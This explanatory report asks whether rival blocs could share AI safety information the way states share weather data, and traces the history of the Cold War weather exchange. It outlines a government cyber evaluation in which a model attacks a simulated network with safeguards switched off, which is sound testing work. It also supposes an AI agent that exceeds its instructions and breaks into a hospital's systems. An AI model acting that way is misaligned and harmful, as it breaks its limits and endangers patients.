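# Can rival blocs share AI safety information the way they share weather data?

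## Weather data, AI safety information and the two blocs

The United States and the Soviet Union exchanged weather observations every day through most of the Cold War, and rival states still do so. Could the United States and China, and the states aligned with each, share information about the dangers of artificial intelligence as routinely? A weather station in Siberia reads the air pressure at a fixed time, and forecasters in other countries, friendly or hostile, have the figure within the hour. If an AI laboratory in Beijing or San Francisco found that its new model could break into a company's computer network unaided, no comparable routine would carry that finding to the other side. The laboratory might tell its own government, publish the finding, or say nothing while it worked out what the model can do.

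A weather observation is a measurement of atmospheric conditions, such as pressure, temperature, wind or humidity, at a stated place and time. It is sent as a short coded message that any forecasting office can read. A national weather service makes and collects these observations and uses them to issue forecasts and warnings. In China this is the China Meteorological Administration, and in the United States it is the National Weather Service. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a United Nations agency, sets the formats and rules, and its World Weather Watch, begun in 1963, joins the national systems into one. The weather exchange is the routine sharing of observations and forecasts among these services.

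### Three kinds of AI safety information

AI safety information has no standard unit like the pressure reading in weather data. It is knowledge about how AI systems fail, what harm they can do and how to test for or limit that harm. This includes very different kinds of information, three of which governments could plausibly share.

A dangerous-capability finding is a discovery that a model can do something harmful, such as find exploitable flaws in software or help make a weapon. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, made one about its own Kimi K3.1 Pro. When it launched the model in October 2026, it described how it had measured the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that use a software flaw to break in) and had deliberately reduced that ability before releasing the weights, the numbers that make up the model and that anyone can then download and run.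 Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called this frankness unusual for a model launch. Findings are often less certain. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Such a suspicion is harder to communicate than a discovery.

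Findings of this kind are dual-use, meaning they serve both protection and attack. A locksmith's note that a certain lock opens with a bent hairpin helps the owner, who will change the lock, but it also helps a burglar. Methods of making AI safer can also be dual-use. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the example of training a model on people's judgements of its answers, a safety technique that also makes the model perform better.

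An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. A government could share the method of an evaluation without the result, or the result without the method. In July 2026 the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government testing bodies, tested Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports both the method and the result. In outline, the method was to have the model attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, along a 32-step path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete. The result was that Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average and finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no defenders and the model was not penalized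 for setting off alarms, so the score does not directly show what Kimi K3 could do to a well-guarded company.

Any such method includes elicitation, the techniques used to get the best performance from a model. The two institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for the test, because testers learn little about whether a model can carry out an attack if it refuses to try. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

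The third kind concerns AI incidents, which are events in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, theft or unexpected behaviour causes or threatens serious harm. An incident notice is a voluntary message from one government to another that an incident has happened. For example, an AI agent run by a company in Shanghai might go beyond its instructions and get into a hospital's computers in Ohio. Beijing could then tell Washington that the intrusion is a malfunction, not an attack, and share what it knows about stopping it. In September 2026, the two governments agreed on a communication line for AI incidents. But they need to agree on what counts as one, and Bucknall and colleagues include a common definition of "AI incident" among the things rivals could usefully work out together. They also point out that existing public incident databases depend on news articles, so they miss events that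 never reach the press.

### What can cross a border

People in the field use "sharing" and "reporting" loosely, but the difference matters a good deal between rivals. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, distinguished three activities at a workshop of the US standards institute (NIST) in May 2026. Its slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (NIST, 2026), define them by purpose, timing, direction and the people involved.

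Information sharing is the continuous exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, so that they can learn from one another and prevent incidents. Incident reporting is a formal notification, typically from a company to its regulator, that a qualifying incident has occurred. It goes to a designated authority within a set time after the event. In incident response, the company's own teams and the affected parties contain the damage and recover from it in real time.

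The weather exchange is information sharing, and so would be most of what the United States and China could send each other. Incident reporting in the Forum's sense has no counterpart between them, because neither government regulates the other and no authority regulates both. Each government could still choose to pass on what it learns from its own companies' reports. An incident notice between them would therefore be information sharing, though as urgent as a report. They could cooperate only in part on incident response. Each might agree to shut down machines on its own soil, but the main work of containment takes place inside the affected systems, and it is hard to picture either government letting the other's engineers in.

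The Forum also warns against information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting obligations. A company that tells its peers about a flaw, and then has to file a report because it did so, will be more reluctant to tell them next time.

### Who the blocs are

In this report, a bloc is a leading AI power and the states that align with it on technology. Britain is an obvious member of the American bloc, as the joint test of Kimi K3 suggests. Japan and the Netherlands are usually counted as members too, but their alignment has limits. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), US senators have proposed bills to compel both countries to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers, which would be unnecessary if the two countries already agreed.

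The members of the Chinese bloc are harder to list. American export rules group China with Russia, Iran, Cuba and other states under a US arms embargo, but that grouping reflects US policy and is weak evidence of which countries follow China on AI.

Many states belong to neither bloc. Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil all buy American chips, and data centres in Malaysia have rented computing power to Chinese companies. Software moves between the blocs even more freely. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, told a US House committee that developers from Japan to Africa, and a growing number of Silicon Valley start-ups, build on Chinese models because they are cheap and anyone can adapt them. Because the blocs are groupings of governments and developers work across them, a safety problem in a Chinese model may well appear first in California.

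### How close the rivalry is in late 2026

Whether a government will share information depends partly on relative gain, which is how much it gains compared with its rival. If two bakeries on one street learn the same trick for saving flour, one might save 100 dollars a week and the other, which bakes more bread, 300. Both are better off, but the first may wish that neither had learned it, because the second can now undercut its prices. Bucknall and colleagues list this among the main risks of cooperation on AI safety, saying that the leading state may hold back for fear that the work will help its rival catch up.

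The size of the American lead over China depends on the measure, more than headlines suggest. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines many tests into one score. In early December, Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, scored 65 on its current index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and ranked twelfth, as 祁 (2026) reports in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*. Six weeks earlier, the same Kimi model had scored 55 on the older version of the index, only three points behind the leader, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The gap grew without Kimi becoming worse, because American companies had released stronger models and Artificial Analysis had changed its tests, adding more real software engineering, research tasks and unpublished questions. 祁 thinks the new version is fairer and that older tests had hidden part of the gap.

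Time is a steadier measure of the gap between models than points. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a scale that stays the same across the years to measure how long ago a publicly available closed model (one whose weights the company keeps to itself) first reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score. On 3 December, it was 93 days. This figure excludes anything the laboratories have not released, so it measures the gap between products, which may differ from the gap between laboratories.

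The gap looks about twice as long in hacking, the skill that matters most for many dangerous-capability findings. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, compares the best open-weight model at hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, with the closed models that had reached its level at least six months earlier. Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits, so a low score for that model may reflect this decision as much as a technical limit.

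Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models change quickly. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, then a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind the frontier. Three months later, Kimi K3 came out and beat the top American models in one set of coding tests. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) treated this result as the end of estimates that showed a comfortable American lead. By December the lead had returned, at least on the newer index. Neither government can count on the current gap lasting as long as an agreement would.

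The United States already bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent time on such chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau says the rule is meant to stop anyone from circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries (BIS 2026). According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another embargoed country. The threshold corresponds to roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is small by the standards of AI training. Data centres that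 already supply more than this have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies operating there, so it also burdens states outside the two blocs.

Moonshot, for one, expects the rule to affect it. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing sources, that the company's usual six months between major releases would stretch to twelve or more if it lost all its overseas computing. The rule came out on the day President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet President Xi for the third time that year. The two governments were discussing AI and restricting each other's access to it in the same week.

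The two blocs also quarrel over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models. In a joint advisory issued in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models without permission and on an industrial scale. They called such campaigns the core of the companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of them. Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job notices and official documents and concluded that Chinese organisations are finding increasingly sophisticated ways to use the outputs of American models (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026).

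Moonshot answers that Kimi K3 owed its leap to the company's own architecture, as 佘 (2026) reports in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. 佘 adds that Kimi improved again in October, after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a company could still use whatever it may have collected in the spring, before the defences improved. Chan regards the campaigns as serious but holds that they cannot fully explain Chinese progress, because distillation improves a model only so far and Chinese laboratories have published real innovations.

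An outsider could not settle the matter without verification, which means checking that what another party says about its systems or conduct is true. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish this from open-ended investigation. Asking what data went into a model is investigation, while confirming that a particular model was trained on a named set of data is verification. In the distillation dispute, a verifier would need to compare Moonshot's training data with the American companies' access logs.

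## How the weather data exchange was built during the Cold War

Weather services began trading observations about a century before the Cold War. In the 1850s the telegraph let meteorologists put readings from many towns onto one map while the weather was still happening, so they could track a storm and warn places downwind. Storms cross small European countries in hours, so forecasters there soon wanted their neighbours' readings too. By the 1860s Paris was the hub of a telegraph exchange across the continent (Edwards 2006, *Meteorology as Infrastructural Globalism*).

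Weather readings from different countries were hard to combine because some countries used British units and others metric, and observers read their instruments at different hours. In 1873 the weather services of Europe and the United States founded the International Meteorological Organization (IMO) to agree on standards. Its members were the directors of weather services, who did not have their governments' backing and were free to ignore its recommendations. The IMO had no permanent office until 1926, and that office never had more than $20,000 a year.

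One early project shows how little the International Meteorological Organization (IMO) could do. In 1905 the French meteorologist Léon Teisserenc de Bort proposed a worldwide telegraph network for weather data. The IMO reduced this to monthly and annual averages from about 500 stations on land, and most of the figures came by post. The averages for 1911 appeared in 1917. Later volumes took up to thirteen years, and the series stopped with the data for 1932. The project fell short because observers used different methods, the telegraph did not reach far enough, and no government had promised to help, with secrecy playing little part.

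Teleprinters and shortwave radio sped up the exchange of weather data between the wars, and by the late 1930s a rough live network covered much of the northern hemisphere. But codes had multiplied along with the technology, and a 1945 handbook left out a survey of them because there were too many. The directors had also argued for years about whether to bring governments in. Some feared that politicians would take over their meetings. Others thought that only governments could make weather services keep to a standard, and their view prevailed after the Second World War, which had stopped nearly all international exchange. Thirty-one governments signed a convention in 1947, and in 1951 the IMO became the WMO and joined the UN system.

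The sceptics had a point about politics, since UN rules reserved full WMO membership for states that the UN recognised, which shut out the People's Republic of China. The WMO offered it observer status instead. According to Edwards, the People's Republic shared no weather data before 1956, which implies that it began sharing some then. It took over China's seat in the WMO only in 1972, the year after the UN recognised it as China's government. Chinese data therefore seem to have entered the exchange about sixteen years before the People's Republic joined the WMO.

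The new agency also could not give orders. Members promised to "do their utmost" to carry out its decisions, but any member could opt out of a decision by writing to the secretary-general with reasons. The Soviet Union, for example, went on observing every two hours when most members thought every three hours was enough. In 1955 the members agreed on two sets of rules. Everyone was expected to follow the "standard" practices, which the world needed for a minimal set of data, while the "recommended" practices were optional. Many countries departed even from the standard practices for years afterwards.

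### The International Geophysical Year

The International Geophysical Year (IGY) was a programme of coordinated measurements of the whole Earth that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. *A benchmark for the environment* (Goossen, 2020) reports that 66 of the world's 97 states took part. The Soviet Union had stayed out of most international science under Stalin and joined only after his death in 1953. Chinese officials had decided to join if Moscow did, but withdrew in protest when the organisers admitted Taiwan at the last minute.

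The International Geophysical Year (IGY) was a trial run of a global network for meteorologists. They used about 2,100 surface stations and 650 upper-air stations, some of them arranged in three lines from pole to pole. Each country sent its readings to the World Data Centers, which copied and distributed them. Three of these centers handled weather data, one in the United States, one in the Soviet Union and one at the World Meteorological Organization in Geneva. Each host paid for its own center, and each center was meant to hold the complete collection, so neither superpower had to ask the other for a copy.

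The centres worked with photographs of paper records, printed in miniature on small cards called microcards. A full set of the weather data filled 16,500 microcards and cost about 6,000 dollars. The same data on punch cards would have weighed about thirty tons. Collecting everything took until 1961, so the data was useful for research but too late for forecasting. In 1959 some delegates wanted the Geneva centre to carry on permanently, but most preferred to leave publication to the national services.

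The Soviet Union gave almost no advance information about its satellites and released only digested findings, according to *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space*, a 1985 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. One reason was that the Soviet civilian and military space programmes were so hard to tell apart that scientists could hardly describe one without revealing the other.

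### Satellites and the World Weather Watch

The American weather satellite also began as a military project. According to Day's *Dark clouds*, the electronics company RCA had designed a television satellite for spying and sold the idea to the US Army. The Pentagon then told the Army that spy satellites were the Air Force's job, and the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun suggested pointing the cameras at clouds. In April 1959 the White House moved the project, now named Tiros, to the civilian space agency NASA, which launched the first Tiros satellite on 1 April 1960.

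That month NASA's head, Keith Glennan, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union each launch a weather satellite and share the data. President Eisenhower was willing to offer this at a coming summit if the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, seemed friendly. Days later the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and both the summit and the plan collapsed.

President Kennedy revived the idea in May 1961, when he asked Congress for 75 million dollars for a satellite system to observe the weather worldwide, in the same speech that committed the United States to a moon landing. In September he told the UN General Assembly that his government would propose cooperation in weather prediction "and eventually in weather control". The journalist Andrew Blum writes in *The Weather Machine* (2019) that Kennedy could have cut the sentence without anyone noticing. But Kennedy's officials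 followed it up, and on 20 December 1961 the Assembly unanimously asked the WMO to study what satellites could do for forecasting and how to organise and pay for it.

Harry Wexler of the US Weather Bureau and his Soviet counterpart Viktor Bugaev worked together in Geneva on the 1962 report that became the founding document of the World Weather Watch. Wexler supplied the name, and Bugaev described the aim as letting any country get weather information on any scale. WMO's *The World Weather Watch at 50* lists the three things they thought it needed: observations from the whole globe, computers to process them, and a telecommunication system to move both data and forecasts. The WMO's members approved the plan in April 1963 and set up a fund and a planning office. Planning took another four years and dozens of reports, 25 of them in 1967 alone, and the first working programme ran from 1968 to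 1971.

Satellites led to more weather stations on the ground because satellite readings need surface measurements to calibrate them. Computer forecasting also increased demand for stations, because a model needs a value at every point of its grid, even in empty patches of the map where a human forecaster could sketch plausible lines.

The World Weather Watch has three levels of centres. National centres each serve one country, regional and specialised centres serve a group of countries or a particular need, and world centres produce analyses and forecasts for very large areas. The original world centres were Washington, Moscow and Melbourne. Nearly all of the centres belong to national weather services.

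### The journey of one balloon sounding

On a summer morning in the mid-1970s, a technician at a weather station in Yakutsk, in eastern Siberia, would release a balloon shortly before midnight Greenwich time, when stations around the world did the same. The balloon carried a radiosonde, a small box with a radio transmitter and sensors for pressure, temperature and humidity. It climbed about 300 metres a minute while the ground crew tracked it to work out the wind, and it burst after about an hour and a half, more than 25 kilometres up. The Soviet weather service paid for the balloon, the radiosonde and the crew.

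The station reports the ascent in an international code made of five-figure groups. Suppose that air pressure fell to 500 hectopascals, about half its value at sea level, at a height of 5,640 metres. The air there was at −15.3 °C, its dew point was 4.5 degrees lower, and the wind blew from due west at 20 metres per second. In code, this becomes:

50564 15345 27020

The first group gives the pressure level (50) and the height in tens of metres (564). In the second, 153 is the temperature, whose odd last digit shows that it is below zero, and 45 is the difference between the temperature and the dew point in tenths of a degree. The third gives the wind's direction in tens of degrees (27) and its speed (020). A forecaster in Ohio who knows no Russian can read all of it. Weather services have since moved to a binary format that carries far more levels, but the principle is the same.

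The message goes by teleprinter to the national centre in Moscow, again at Soviet expense. Staff there combine it with reports from other stations into a bulletin, whose heading shows the type of data, the country and the time. The centre is also a telecommunication hub, so it sends the bulletin along the trunk circuits to other hubs, which forward it to the centres that need it. The countries at either end of a circuit normally share its cost.

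As a world centre, Moscow also uses the sounding in its own analyses and forecasts, which it sends over the same circuits to countries that cannot run a large model themselves. Washington receives both the finished maps and the coded sounding, which it runs through its own computer. The Soviet and American governments each pay for their own computers.

The American model already has an estimate for the air over Yakutsk, left over from its previous forecast. Say that the estimate is −13.3 °C, two degrees warmer than the balloon's reading. Neither figure is exact. If the forecast is typically wrong by 1 degree and the balloon by half a degree, and the two errors are unrelated, the best combination gives the balloon this weight:

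1² / (1² + 0.5²) = 0.8

The new estimate is −13.3 + 0.8 × (−15.3 + 13.3) = −14.9 °C. The program also adjusts the points around Yakutsk by smaller amounts, then runs the forecast from the corrected values. Since weather at these latitudes mostly travels from west to east, a better estimate for Siberia today can improve the forecast for Oregon later in the week.

The WMO itself pays for very little of the network. Its early secretariat arranged meetings and printed the rules, and its whole budget in 1968 was nearly 4 million dollars. By Edwards' figures, the WMO and the UN's development programmes had spent about 55 million dollars by 1972 to help countries too poor to maintain stations. This help included some 700 expert missions and 1,500 training fellowships. The United States gave most of the money in the WMO's own assistance fund. The Soviet Union gave about half as much as the Americans,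 almost all of it in equipment and services, and Britain and France gave about a tenth each. The two rivals were thus the main donors to a network they both used.

### The Cold Line

Moscow and Washington also set up their own direct link. In June 1962 Hugh Dryden of NASA and Anatoly Blagonravov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences provisionally agreed on three joint space projects, and a US document released by the CIA lists the exchange of satellite weather data first. Such data go out of date quickly, and the US Air Force's *Dryden-Blagonravov Talks Status Report* (1963) records the view that each side should finish sending its pictures within six hours of taking them for forecasters to be able to use them.

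A protocol of June 1964 specified that the line would carry conventional weather data first, and satellite data from early 1965. NASA told President Johnson that the Soviet side had tried hard to get out of an earlier promise to pay half the cost, but had given way when the Americans insisted. Data began to flow between Moscow and Suitland, Maryland, outside Washington, in October 1964, according to *The Partnership*, NASA's history of the joint Apollo–Soyuz flight. People called the link the "Cold Line" to distinguish it from the "hot line", the emergency connection the two governments had agreed on in 1963.

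The Soviet Union began sending data from its weather satellite Cosmos 122 in August 1966, about a year and a half late. The Press' *Weather Data* (1966) reported that the "surprise move" cheered officials in Washington. According to *Kosmos 122*, infrared pictures from the satellite reached Suitland from mid-September until late October.

American scientists found that the data arrived late and was poorer than they had expected. *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space* blames this partly on Soviet intransigence and partly on a lack of equipment for processing data. The lack of equipment deserves some weight as an explanation, because NASA had told Johnson in 1964 that it found the technical reasons for Soviet delays "quite plausible". The same study calls the line "long inactive" before the Soviet data arrived in the later 1960s. That is hard to reconcile with a start in October 1964,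 unless it refers only to satellite data or the early traffic soon stopped. NASA's *U.S.-Soviet Agreement* (1971) shows that the two sides were still promising to improve the exchange that year, and the line closed in 1984.

In 1965 Dryden told Congress that the joint projects as a whole involved limited coordination and some exchange of information, but not true cooperation.

The ordinary exchange did not depend on the Cold Line, so this poor record is weak evidence about it. Even during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the weather services of Cuba and the United States kept exchanging routine readings. Satellite pictures were harder to share because they came from new machines, closely related to missiles and spy satellites, that the Soviet Union did not want outsiders to examine. AI safety information looks more like the satellite pictures than the balloon readings, in that a test result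 can also reveal something about a system that its owner guards.

### Four explanations

Historians have found more self-interest in the two governments' decision to build the exchange together than the WMO's own short history suggests. That history credits the governments, which agreed on little else, with "setting aside their political differences".

Edwards argues that the system gradually bound its members. Under the IMO, countries cooperated when it suited them. As stations, codes, circuits and computers grew into one shared infrastructure, working alone became too expensive for most countries. Around 1960 even the US Air Force's weather service and the Swedish air force dropped some of their own forecasts and relied on public ones.

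Elena Aronova, who studied the data centres of the International Geophysical Year (IGY), argues that the United States and the Soviet Union traded geophysical data. The data mattered to the military, the two countries held most of them, and they became an "exchange currency", according to a summary of her argument in the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Doing Things with Data*. On this view, the World Data Centers existed mainly to accumulate that currency.

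Goossen sees the American military's need for data about the planet as the main force behind the International Geophysical Year (IGY). Submarines and long-range missiles required precise knowledge of the oceans, the atmosphere and the Earth's shape, which no country could gather alone. The scientists who organised the IGY played down this military purpose and presented the project as peaceful and non-political. Lloyd Berkner, the American who first proposed it, had advised the State Department on science and foreign relations. In a confidential appendix, he recommended gathering intelligence through American scientists who worked with foreign colleagues.

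Angelina Callahan's *Weather Satellites and the Ethos of Global Collaboration in the Cold War* (2014) describes how NASA turned the Tiros satellites, which began as a national security project, into something the United States could offer the world. Her earlier paper, *World Weather Watch and the Cold War* (Long, 2010), adds that the superpowers competed to look open and generous as well as to be first. Blum takes a similar view in *Science Without Borders* (Eos, 2023), calling the World Weather Watch a way of using technology to extend American influence.

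These explanations overlap, but different ones are better supported at different points. Edwards' shared infrastructure cannot explain how cooperation began, because little of it existed in 1954, when the Soviet Union began negotiating to join the IGY. Goossen's documents are much better evidence for that period, at least on the American side, but they explain less about smaller countries. Swiss leaders, for instance, thought it obvious that their country could not stay out of something so large, and scientists in many places saw a chance to get money and equipment.

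Military need could also have led governments to stop sharing weather data. In December 1960 General Thomas Power, who commanded the American nuclear bombers, warned that it would be "only reasonable" for Moscow to cut off its weather data, since American spy satellites needed forecasts of cloud over the Soviet Union. He wanted the Air Force to have its own weather satellite. Moscow did hide the locations of some stations near its northern borders, but Edwards finds few interruptions in the exchange through most of the Cold War. The military value of data is therefore not enough to predict whether a government will share them.

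The talks over the Cold Line best fit Aronova's account of data as a currency. According to Harper (2010), in *"Cool line" for "hot line" times*, officials discussed which side would gain more from the data, and the dispute over costs also supports that account. But the United States gave its satellite pictures away. From Tiros VIII onwards, any country could receive them directly with about $32,000 worth of standard parts, according to Time's *Meteorology Watching the World's Weather*. By 1975 a hundred weather bureaus had the equipment. Callahan's competition for goodwill explains this better than trade does, and Harper likewise finds that Johnson hoped to draw non-aligned countries towards the United States.

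Callahan also holds that the Cold Line gave the World Weather Watch its political basis, but the WMO's members approved the Watch in April 1963, eighteen months before the line carried any data. Her claim is more plausible if applied to the June 1962 agreement that led to the line. Diplomacy does not fully explain Tiros either. Day notes that the civilian Weather Bureau wanted the satellite and that no military sponsor was clearly willing to pay for it, so NASA was a natural home for it anyway.

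Edwards' account best fits what happened later. The Cold Line, which served two parties, closed in 1984, while the World Weather Watch, on which nearly every country relied, carried on. But the exchange between Cuba and the United States survived the 1962 crisis, before the World Weather Watch existed. Shared infrastructure may later have made the exchange harder to leave, although countries already had reasons to stay in it. The two blocs have no such infrastructure for AI safety information, so it could help keep them sharing only after they had found other reasons to start.

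## Why the weather exchange lasted, and when it stopped

Governments abandon many joint projects after a few years, but the weather exchange has outlived the Soviet Union. Five conditions could explain why it lasted:

1. Each side needs the other's data.
2. Giving the data costs little.
3. The rival's gain does not threaten the giver.
4. The receiver can check the data.
5. The exchange is routine and uses a fixed format.

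The balloon readings from Yakutsk seem to meet all of these conditions. Forecasters in Washington want the readings, and forecasters in Moscow want other countries' readings in return. Russia launches the balloons for its own forecasts anyway, so sharing the readings takes little more than a short message. A better forecast in Ohio doesn't leave a farmer in Siberia worse off. Forecasters in Washington can compare each reading with their own short-range forecast and notice if it looks wrong. The message goes out at fixed hours in a fixed code, so nobody in Moscow has to decide each morning whether to send it.

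But the exchange could meet all five conditions and still have lasted for another reason, such as the superpowers' wish to look generous. A better test is to see which condition had failed when countries stopped sharing, or nearly did. Forecasters can also measure one condition, the need for other countries' data, by experiment.

### What forecasts lose without other countries' data

In a data-denial experiment, forecasters predict a past season's weather twice, once with every observation and once without those from a chosen region. The difference in error shows how much the omitted observations improved the forecast.

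The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which European governments fund jointly, has run several of these experiments. *The value of targeted observations* (Buizza et al., 2007) describes one that left out every observation over the Pacific between 30 and 80 degrees north, including those from satellites, for the winter of 2003/04. The experiment tested two-day forecasts of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, a standard test because the pattern of these heights steers the storms below. Over western and central North America, the typical error rose from 16.96 to 27.49 metres, or by 62 per cent. The Pacific observations let forecasters look about 19 hours further ahead with the same accuracy. Leaving out the Atlantic data raised the error over Europe from 17.87 to 25.98 metres, or by 45 per cent.

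Data over an ocean come from many countries' satellites, ships and aircraft, so no single country could withhold that much. These figures are closer to the value of the whole exchange than to that of one member.

The losses also depend on wind direction. *The value of targeted observations* (Kelly, Thépaut and colleagues, 2007), the first paper on the same experiments, found that leaving out Pacific data harmed forecasts for North America up to eight days ahead but hardly changed those for Europe. Leaving out Atlantic data made no difference to North American forecasts. A country therefore mostly needs data from upwind. The United States lies downwind of Siberia and China, across the Pacific, while Moscow lies downwind of Europe. So Washington probably needed Soviet balloon data more than Moscow needed American data, though Moscow had good reason to want readings from Western Europe.

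Cold War forecasters probably needed foreign data even more than these figures suggest. Kelly and colleagues repeated the Pacific test with an older method of combining observations, which ECMWF used until 1997, and many more of the two-day forecasts for North America went badly wrong. The newer method makes better use of the observations that remain.

In January 2015 Russia cut its balloon launches from two a day to one to save money, which unintentionally provided a test of how much its data improves forecasts. It had 111 of the world's roughly 800 balloon stations, more than any other country. *Global radiosonde network under pressure* (Ingleby, Rodwell and Isaksen, 2016) describes how ECMWF's automatic monitoring detected the gap that month. The centre then reran its forecasts for the winter of 2013/14 without the launches that Russia had since cut. Errors in two-day forecasts over Russia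 rose by 4 to 10 per cent. The larger errors spread east across the Pacific and eventually affected the whole northern hemisphere, where the loss of accuracy equalled about half a year of progress in forecasting.

Satellites could not fill the gap, partly because snow and ice make it hard for them to measure the lower air over Siberia in winter. Few aircraft report from there either.

ECMWF presented its results to the Russian weather service, Roshydromet, and the WMO also complained. In April 2015, Roshydromet went back to two launches a day. The timing suggests the evidence helped, but does not prove it. Russia also had a selfish reason to listen, since forecasts for Russia were the first to get worse.

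An earlier American experiment gave a less clear result. Between January 1994 and December 1999, the number of Russian stations launching balloons fell by 65 to 70 per cent, again mostly because of tight budgets. In *Impact of Lost Russian RAOBs on Numerical Weather Prediction Skill*, Tracton, Kistler and colleagues reran forecasts for January 1994 without data from the stations that had since stopped launching. Short-range forecasts were about 3 per cent worse both around Japan and in the rest of Asia, but the researchers found no consistent harm beyond three days. When they left out all the Russian balloons, forecasts were clearly worse even beyond three days.

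Losing two thirds of the stations mattered less in this test than losing half the launches did in 2015. One likely reason is that the forecasts in this test were less accurate to begin with. The American researchers used a coarse model from 1995 with many other errors, and they describe the effect of the missing balloons beyond three days as noise compared with those errors. The effect of a missing observation is easier to detect with a better model. Their test also covered only one month.

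AI forecasting still needs observations. In *A comparison of observing system experiments* (2026), ECMWF removed all the readings from balloons, ground stations, ships and aircraft but kept the satellite data. Its AI system, which learned from past weather instead of using equations for the atmosphere, lost about six hours of accuracy in five-day forecasts for the northern hemisphere. It generally lost more accuracy than the conventional system but still forecast better. When some observations were removed from an early version of another AI system, which learns directly from raw observations, its losses were up to a hundred times those of the conventional system.

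Today's blocs also need weather data from one another. ECMWF lists three satellites from China's Fengyun-3 series among those that fed its forecasts in 2022, alongside American, European and Japanese ones.

### When sharing pays

A country that needs its rival's data might still prefer to take the data and send nothing back, so need alone does not keep an exchange going. A simple game shows when a country would do this. In each round, two countries decide whether to send their data. A country gains *b* if it receives the other's data and loses *c* if it sends its own.

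Each country also dislikes its rival's net gain, and *w*, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much. At *w* = 0, a country cares only about its own forecasts. At *w* = 0.5, it would give up half a point to stop its rival from gaining one. If either country cheats by taking data without sending any, the exchange ends for good.

While both countries share, each gains *b* − *c* per round and subtracts *w* times its rival's equal gain, which leaves (1 − *w*)(*b* − *c*). A country that cheats gains *b* and adds *w* times its rival's loss of *c*, so it gets *b* + *wc* in that round and nothing afterward.

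The choice therefore depends on how much the future counts. Let δ be the weight that a country puts on the next round compared with this one. The round after that counts for δ², the following one for δ³, and so on. Added together, all the rounds of sharing are worth (1 − *w*)(*b* − *c*)/(1 − δ). Sharing is at least as good as cheating if this is no smaller than *b* + *wc*, which means:

δ ≥ 1 − (1 − *w*)(*b* − *c*)/(*b* + *wc*)

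The table shows the smallest δ at which sharing holds when *b* is 10. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from real weather data.

| Cost of giving | *w* = 0 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 1 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| *c* = 5 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| *c* = 9 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

If each country loses little by giving data and doesn't mind the other's gain, they will share even when the next round counts for only a tenth as much as this one. With moderate rivalry, the next round must count for at least 57% as much. If each country also loses nearly as much by giving data as it gains by receiving them, the minimum rises to 97%, and a slight doubt about whether the exchange will continue is enough to end it.

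Routine exchange matters in this game because it shortens the rounds. Suppose a country values next year's benefits at 90 per cent of this year's. If the exchange were yearly, δ would be 0.9, which is too low for four of the nine cases in the table. But balloons go up twice a day, so the same country's δ from one launch to the next is about 0.9999, which is high enough for all nine.

Checking matters for a similar reason. If a country could send false readings for a year before anyone found out, it would gain from cheating for that whole year, and each round would in effect last a year. ECMWF noticed Russia's 2015 cut within weeks.

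As *w* approaches 1, the threshold also approaches 1, and no amount of patience is enough. This fits the history rather well, since the exchange survived the Cold War and stopped in the world wars. But the fit is weak evidence, because nobody measured *w* beforehand, and anyone can explain a breakdown afterwards by saying that *w* must have gone up.

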